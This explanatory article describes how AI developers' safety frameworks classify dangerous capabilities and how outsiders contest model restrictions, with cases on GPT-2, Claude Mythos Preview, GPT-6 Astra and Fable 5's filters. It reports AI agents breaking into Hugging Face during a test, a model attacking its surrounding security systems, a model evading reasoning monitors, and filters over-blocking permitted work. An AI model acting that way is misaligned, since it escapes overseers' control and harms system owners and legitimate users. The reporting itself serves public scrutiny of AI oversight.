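# Contesting a Developer's Classification of an AI Model as Hazardous or Restricted

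## What is an internal hazard classification, and who decides it?

An internal hazard classification is a developer's own finding that an AI model has or lacks a defined dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems. Companies that build the most capable models test for such capabilities. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities they look for, how they test, what protections they add, and who in the company makes the decisions. Developers usually classify their models under such a framework. The classification matters to outsiders because it affects who may use the model, what it will do for them, and how well the developer protects everyone else from misuse.

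A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. Safeguards are measures that block or limit dangerous use, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, identity checks, and training that makes a model refuse. A restriction is a limit on who may use a model or on what it will do for them, whether or not a classification requires it. Safeguards and restrictions can overlap, as when a filter that stops a model from writing attack code for criminals also blocks a security engineer who needs such code to test her own network.

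Developers can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Over-restriction means limiting a model more than its real danger warrants, and the people it harms usually know about it because the model has refused their requests. Under-classification means rating a model as less dangerous than it is. Any harm from this falls on the general public, most of whom will never learn that anyone rated the model. Over-restriction concerns a model's limits rather than its rating, so a developer can over-restrict a model that it has classified correctly. An under-classified model may also do no harm if the developer limits it for some other reason.

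Unlike a government's designation, a developer's classification is a finding by a private company under a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, which places legal duties on the company that provides it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has separate documents for legal compliance and internal policy. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

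### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest of the large developers' frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first issued this voluntary policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy sets four capability thresholds, two of which concern weapons. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The other two thresholds concern AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work and AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research;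 none of the four covers cyberattack.

The research threshold shows how much judgment a classification can involve. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring about 81-fold. To apply this test, staff must estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace does not meet the test, even if AI tools make that pace far faster than it would otherwise be, and conceded that the threshold has proven hard to put into practice. In February,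 when it found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier research threshold, the company had already written that ruling it out took more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic publishes its findings in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models and some that only staff use. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, including their view on whether any model has crossed a threshold. Colleagues comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the draft and comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. Afterwards they inform the Board and the Long-Term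 Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect directors to its Board.

The Board and the Trust need to approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to proceed. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools, and Anthropic measures it against other developers' AI systems. The argument that a model adds little risk is tempting for competing companies because each can point to the others, which may be why Anthropic requires higher-level approval for it.

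Anthropic does not repeat this cycle for every model. Each new release comes with a system card, a published document describing the model's tests, risks and protections. Anthropic adds a further analysis when the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, but the policy does not set out a sequence of drafting, comment and notification for them. If someone disputes a model's rating in the first weeks after release, that rating may therefore not yet have gone through Anthropic's fullest procedure.

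Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. Because Anthropic itself decides whether a model crosses that threshold, wrongly finding that it falls short also removes the duty to bring in a reviewer. Crossing a weapons threshold does not create this duty. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to fill part of this gap by requesting a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

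The reviewers get fairly full information but have little power over the outcome. They must understand how capability tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company can withhold information from them only when the law requires it or when necessary to protect its legal rights. It asks them to publish, within 30 days, their view of its reasoning, its redactions and any key claims they disagree with. But they receive the report at about the same time as the Board, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided, and no clause requires Anthropic to change a finding in response to their review.

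About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so a wrong classification would pass if staff had followed the right steps.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new route to such harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development,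 whether or not it plans to release the model.

These levels have mattered most in cybersecurity. There a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

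Classification begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what others might later get out of it. Staff put the scores and their caveats into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its finding.

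For a model over a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also receives a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections sufficiently reduce the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different conditions, but its role is advisory. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and appoints its members and chair. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision, a more explicit power than Anthropic's directors have under the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI promises less outside scrutiny. It brings in independent testers when it thinks a release warrants them, and the Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, seek an independent expert opinion.

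The 2025 text still appears to be the latest public version, though OpenAI has been working on a replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on 18 August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked to the April 2025 version as the framework in force. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

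OpenAI's practice may have changed since its 2025 framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release within the framework's scope. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review at every stage from training to public release, and states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The newer wording could reflect loose drafting or a smaller role for the group. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

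### Google DeepMind, and the position of outsiders

Google DeepMind has a similar process. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework calls the thresholds critical capability levels, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to flag models before they reach one. When a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. As at Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who judge the model are employees of the company that wants to sell it.

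None of the three frameworks gives an outsider a way to request reconsideration. A refused customer, an independent researcher or a member of the public can write to the company, but its framework doesn't require it to answer, reconsider or give reasons. Employees have more options. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. It also gives at least 200 of them the full text of each Risk Report. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or how the company carries it out, and employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Even these channels are mainly for reporting that someone broke the rules. They are poorly suited to a scientist who accepts that colleagues followed every step but thinks they drew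 the wrong conclusion from the data.

Outsiders otherwise take part by invitation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work with it as embedded assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. By either account, the assessors learn about how OpenAI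 evaluates and manages risk, but the published terms do not let them or anyone else force it to reconsider a classification.

### GPT-6 Astra

The procedure is hardest to apply when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. "Cannot rule out" is neither finding, and describes the interval in which the group wants more evidence. The 2025 framework offers little guidance on that interval beyond "extreme caution" for models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical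 level. Before reaching a finding, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and published a summary of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the protective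 sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

This evidence fits the first of the two conditions for Critical better than the second, since most of it concerns finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how many systems count as "many", or whether one browser and one operating system are enough to represent them. It relied on the evidence "all together", which is legitimate because the framework calls for holistic judgment. But this means an outsider who wanted to dispute the finding in either direction would have no fixed score to challenge.

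The designation also raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's appendix lists measures for the High level only, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. In the announcement four days later, it described what protections at this level must achieve, against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and concluded that Astra's safeguards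 were sufficient for release. If that description counts as the missing Critical standard, no further halt was required, though one can object that a standard is weak when the company first publishes it alongside its own finding of compliance. Outsiders had no procedure for raising this objection with the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A small group of testers would get its strongest cyber functions first, followed by vetted defenders through a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where the models could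 attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task, Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried in 56% of cases. The overview also reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI judged it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

OpenAI also expected to block some harmless work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees safety, told reporters that the extra measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". OpenAI wrote that the safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended. It accepted some over-restriction for a time so that it could release a model with a Critical rating.

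A developer can give a model its highest hazard rating and still put it on general sale, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic did the reverse earlier in 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release over its cyber abilities, although its policy has no cyber threshold. Neither company broke its framework merely by separating the release decision from the rating. Anthropic had clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where its policy does not require it, and OpenAI's framework allows release at any level if the company judges its safeguards sufficient.

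The two decisions are separate partly because they concern different things. OpenAI classifies a model by what it can do with its refusals largely removed, and it measured Astra's published exploit results with Daybreak Blue access. A restriction applies to the product a given customer receives. A security researcher whom OpenAI shuts out of Astra's cyber functions would therefore gain little by proving that the model falls just short of Critical, because the company could keep the limits anyway. She would have to show that the limits are excessive. If a critic persuaded a developer that it had rated a model too low, the developer's own framework would oblige it to justify its safeguards at a higher level, but the model might stay on sale throughout.

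## What happened when outsiders said a model was restricted without good reason?

The best-known disputes over restrictions concern OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each company held back its model because people might misuse it, and critics said the company had exaggerated the danger. The critics had no appeal body, so they argued in public, often with evidence gathered without access to the model.

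### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt with plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, watching for misuse between releases. Critics objected that OpenAI had shown little evidence of danger, made its results hard to check, and gained a lot of publicity. Outsiders could test the smaller versions, and in August two computer science graduates published their own reconstruction of the full-size model.

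OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. This didn't settle whether the restriction had been justified, because one would expect little misuse either if the model had never been dangerous or if the delay had given people time to prepare.

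### The case for restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.

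They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. Another copy of the model then checked whether the resulting report was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, this process found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

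Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 could also find flaws, but could rarely exploit them. When the team asked it to attack flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to develop exploits had concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

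Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes for some of the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and altering the document changes the code. When Anthropic releases the details, readers can use the hashes to confirm that it held the same documents in April, but until then they can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are real.

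The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Security researchers outside these organisations had no general right to use the model, even to test Anthropic's reasons for withholding it.

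Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, as the company stated in a footnote to the system card. In the card, Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risks that the framework covers as low. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it put the model on general sale. Critics therefore had no finding that the model had crossed a threshold to dispute, and could argue only that Anthropic had misjudged the cyber danger. They also had no regulator with power over the release to turn to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded the restriction and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.

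### Missing false-positive rates

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, the share of reported flaws that do not exist. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, similarly argued that someone must check every claimed vulnerability because these models can invent them. If most of the thousands of flaws Anthropic announced were imaginary, the model would be less of an advance than it appeared.

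Anthropic had offered a partial answer. Its contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But the figure covers only agreement on severity, and the reports had already passed the model's own check, so it cannot show how often the model raised false alarms. Carlini and colleagues had stronger evidence for flaws in how programs use memory, because an automatic tool can confirm them. They had found no false positives among these in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

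Partners later gave favourable but less precise accounts. AIFlow (2026) reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found a low false-positive rate. In TechRadar's *After one month most partners have each found hundreds*, Anthropic said that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and considered Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare itself complained that AI models generally produce far more hedged guesses than solid findings, but it called Mythos Preview a clear improvement, particularly at combining several flaws into a working attack.

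By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. This is a much better answer than Anthropic had in April, but it has limits. Anthropic engaged the firms, which had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates and prioritized the most serious. The total also combines findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and it includes real bugs that someone had already reported and others that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact, and maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to them.

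Khlaaf's objection was fair when she made it, but the later figures resolve much of it for the findings that people have checked. The objection bears more on how useful the model is to defenders than on how dangerous it is. A volunteer who maintains free software may have to read every false report, while an attacker needs only one real flaw and can discard the failures automatically. Even a high false-positive rate would therefore not have shown that the model was safe to release.

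### Claims that smaller or open models could do the same

If people can already do the same work with cheaper tools, withholding Mythos Preview protects nobody and only inconveniences its legitimate users. Several security researchers tried to test this argument about marginal risk. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reported experiments by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. His team showed the relevant code for two vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement to eight small or inexpensive models, most of which anyone can download.

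All eight models found the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, which would let a stranger take full control of certain machines. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on very large numbers wrapping around to negative ones. Only one model worked out the whole chain of steps, and another worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but the OpenBSD code as sound.

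Fort acknowledged that these were narrow tests. The models received the right piece of code and some context, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. The OpenBSD prompt also directed them to the faulty comparison. After a reader raised the question, AISLE tested six of the models on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Only one recognised the repair in all three runs. Three reported a vulnerability every time, so flagging the original code does not show that they can distinguish it from the repaired version.

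Other researchers got mixed results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with a background in penetration testing, describes a test by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. The essay reports that no model found either flaw in any trial, and that most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. But when another company, Vidoc, tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs while GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 succeeded with one set-up and failed with another, which suggests that the surrounding instructions and tools matter a great deal.

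AISLE then built a simple scanner to search code without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that small models running in this scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, but it did not claim that they found the OpenBSD one again. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reported similar success with commercial models and his own open-source framework. He argued that much of the ability to find flaws lies in the software that manages a model's work.

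These experiments weaken the claim that finding such flaws requires a restricted model. They provide less evidence about exploits, which were Anthropic's main concern. AISLE asked its models to describe attacks on FreeBSD but did not have them build or run any. Mythos Preview had fit that attack into limited space by splitting it across many network requests. None of AISLE's models proposed this, though some suggested other solutions that might work. The same Forum essay reports that on ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used to test Astra, Mythos Preview reached full control for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

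Anthropic's case also depends on who uses the model. A security expert may be able to get useful results by building a scanner around a cheap model. Engineers without security training produced exploits overnight with Mythos Preview, which suggests that it could give similar power to non-experts. To show that the restriction was pointless, critics would need to match that result with public models and equally unskilled users, which the AISLE experiments did not attempt.

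### Suspicion of marketing or scarce computing power

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received a Mythos scan of its code that found one low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had previously found a dozen or more, though he conceded that those may have been easier to detect. Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The security writer Bruce Schneier also dismissed it as marketing, citing research by AISLE. He advises AISLE, which competes with Anthropic's approach, so both he and the company have a stake in the dispute.

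Curl is a poor test of the model's limits because experts and AI tools have examined it so often, and it does far less than a browser or an operating system. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, and Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them, more than Mozilla had fixed in the previous 15 months. These figures make it hard to dismiss the model as mere publicity, but Anthropic may still have welcomed the attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch with GPT-2's and pointed out that a company whose model leads its rivals has little to lose by creating a stir before it starts selling.

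Some outsiders also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. This is somewhat plausible because Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. But a company short of capacity can raise prices, limit usage or open a waiting list instead of restricting customers to cybersecurity work. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal capacity plans to test the suspicion properly.

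Neither motive would settle whether the restriction was justified. Anthropic could have benefited from publicity and lacked spare computing capacity, and still have been right about the danger. Evidence of a commercial motive is a reason to check the company's technical claims more carefully.

### What the UK institute confirmed

The most useful outside check came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

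Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on isolated tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that it completed more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" challenges, roughly level with Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. It also completed 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These results support Anthropic's claim of an advance, mostly in the ability to sustain a long attack.

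The April tests left much of the danger unmeasured. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems leading to the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

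In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, outperforming GPT-5.5, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that both models had advanced substantially faster than AISI expected in February, when it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

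OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, so the comparison could be used to argue either that Anthropic was too cautious, because a public model was close behind, or that OpenAI was not cautious enough. AISI measured what the models could do, which cannot settle how much risk a company should accept.

The dispute ended without a decision on whether the restriction was justified. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public as Claude Fable 5. The timing fits Anthropic's stated plan to give defenders a head start while it developed protections, but it would also fit a publicity campaign or a temporary shortage of computing power. Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction.

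### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a flagship model, but withheld it from the public for the time being, citing safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cyber defenders and early testers received it first, the defenders through a trusted access programme called Fairwind. Google had previously restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a more specialised model that can also serve both attackers and defenders. Khlaaf's objection to Anthropic would apply to that model too, since Google had not published its false-positive rates, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

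Argon's general restriction lasted 13 days. Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) reported that Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. Google said it had evaluated Argon for malicious use and other risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google also had a commercial reason to move quickly, because it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

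Google kept a narrower restriction. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that vetted defenders can use a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, and that the company planned to admit hundreds more partners to its Fairwind programme. A security researcher outside the programme can now buy access to Argon, but if its guardrails block her work, she has to persuade Google to admit her.

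## What can a user or researcher who is refused access do?

If a developer blocks someone's request, that person can report the block as a mistake or apply to join a trusted access programme. If the developer closes their account, they can appeal. The developer's own staff decide each case and consider only that request, application or account.

### How a restriction reaches one person

Developers enforce many restrictions with filters, which are often smaller AI systems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Fable 5. When a filter detects a biology task that Anthropic restricts, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

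The filters check everything the model reads, including its memory, attached files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Text the user never typed can therefore cause a block. Customers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no substitute answer unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says these categories have its lowest rates of false positives (harmless requests that are blocked), but does not give the rates.

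Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards may wrongly flag such work as misuse by the user or as unauthorised action by the model. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. If the safeguards were triggered by the model's action, proving good intentions may do little to help the user.

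### What the protest over Fable 5 changed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. One user posted the model's refusal to answer "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get an answer even to "hello". He suspected the biology in his chat history was the cause, which would fit Anthropic's description of what the filters scan.

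Anthropic had expected such complaints. It wrote in August that it had knowingly accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help unavailable elsewhere. Harmless and harmful requests are also hard to tell apart in this field. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

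Anthropic restricted help with AI development differently, without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it would weaken the model's answers to requests such as designing the infrastructure for training large models. Its methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal computations. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

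A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model can't do any better and so have no reason to complain. Hidden weakening could also distort outside tests. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development would have underestimated it, and might then have argued that its developer had exaggerated the danger.

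Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the undisclosed limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Futurism reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Days earlier, it had warned that AI systems able to build their successors might escape human control. The safety concern may be sincere, but the limit also hampers Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced its decision.

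Anthropic kept the limit, but by the next day it had apologised and announced that it would make the intervention visible. Users would get a notice with either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!* made a similar objection and compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival applications on Windows. In October, Anthropic still listed distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design among the tasks that could cause a fallback to a weaker model.

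The protest's effect on the biology filter is harder to judge, because Anthropic said in launch week that it was already working to reduce unnecessary blocks. Its staff then rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. It did not report what share of the remaining blocks were mistakes, so this improvement doesn't show how accurate the filter has become. Fable 5 could now answer a student's questions about cells, but it remained unsuitable for professional drug research because Anthropic deliberately continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

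Complaints about the cyber filters continued too. After Fable 5 returned in July, following a government order that interrupted its release, users reported that the filters kept passing programming tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to *False Positives*, an article from the news site it-daily. In September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. It also began to let the model search for software flaws, but still redirected requests to write exploits or do penetration testing, in which an expert attacks a system with its owner's permission.

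### Applying for trusted access

Professionals whose work the filters still block can ask Anthropic for looser ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which had admitted its first participants by September. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a separate three-tier scheme for security professionals.

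| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

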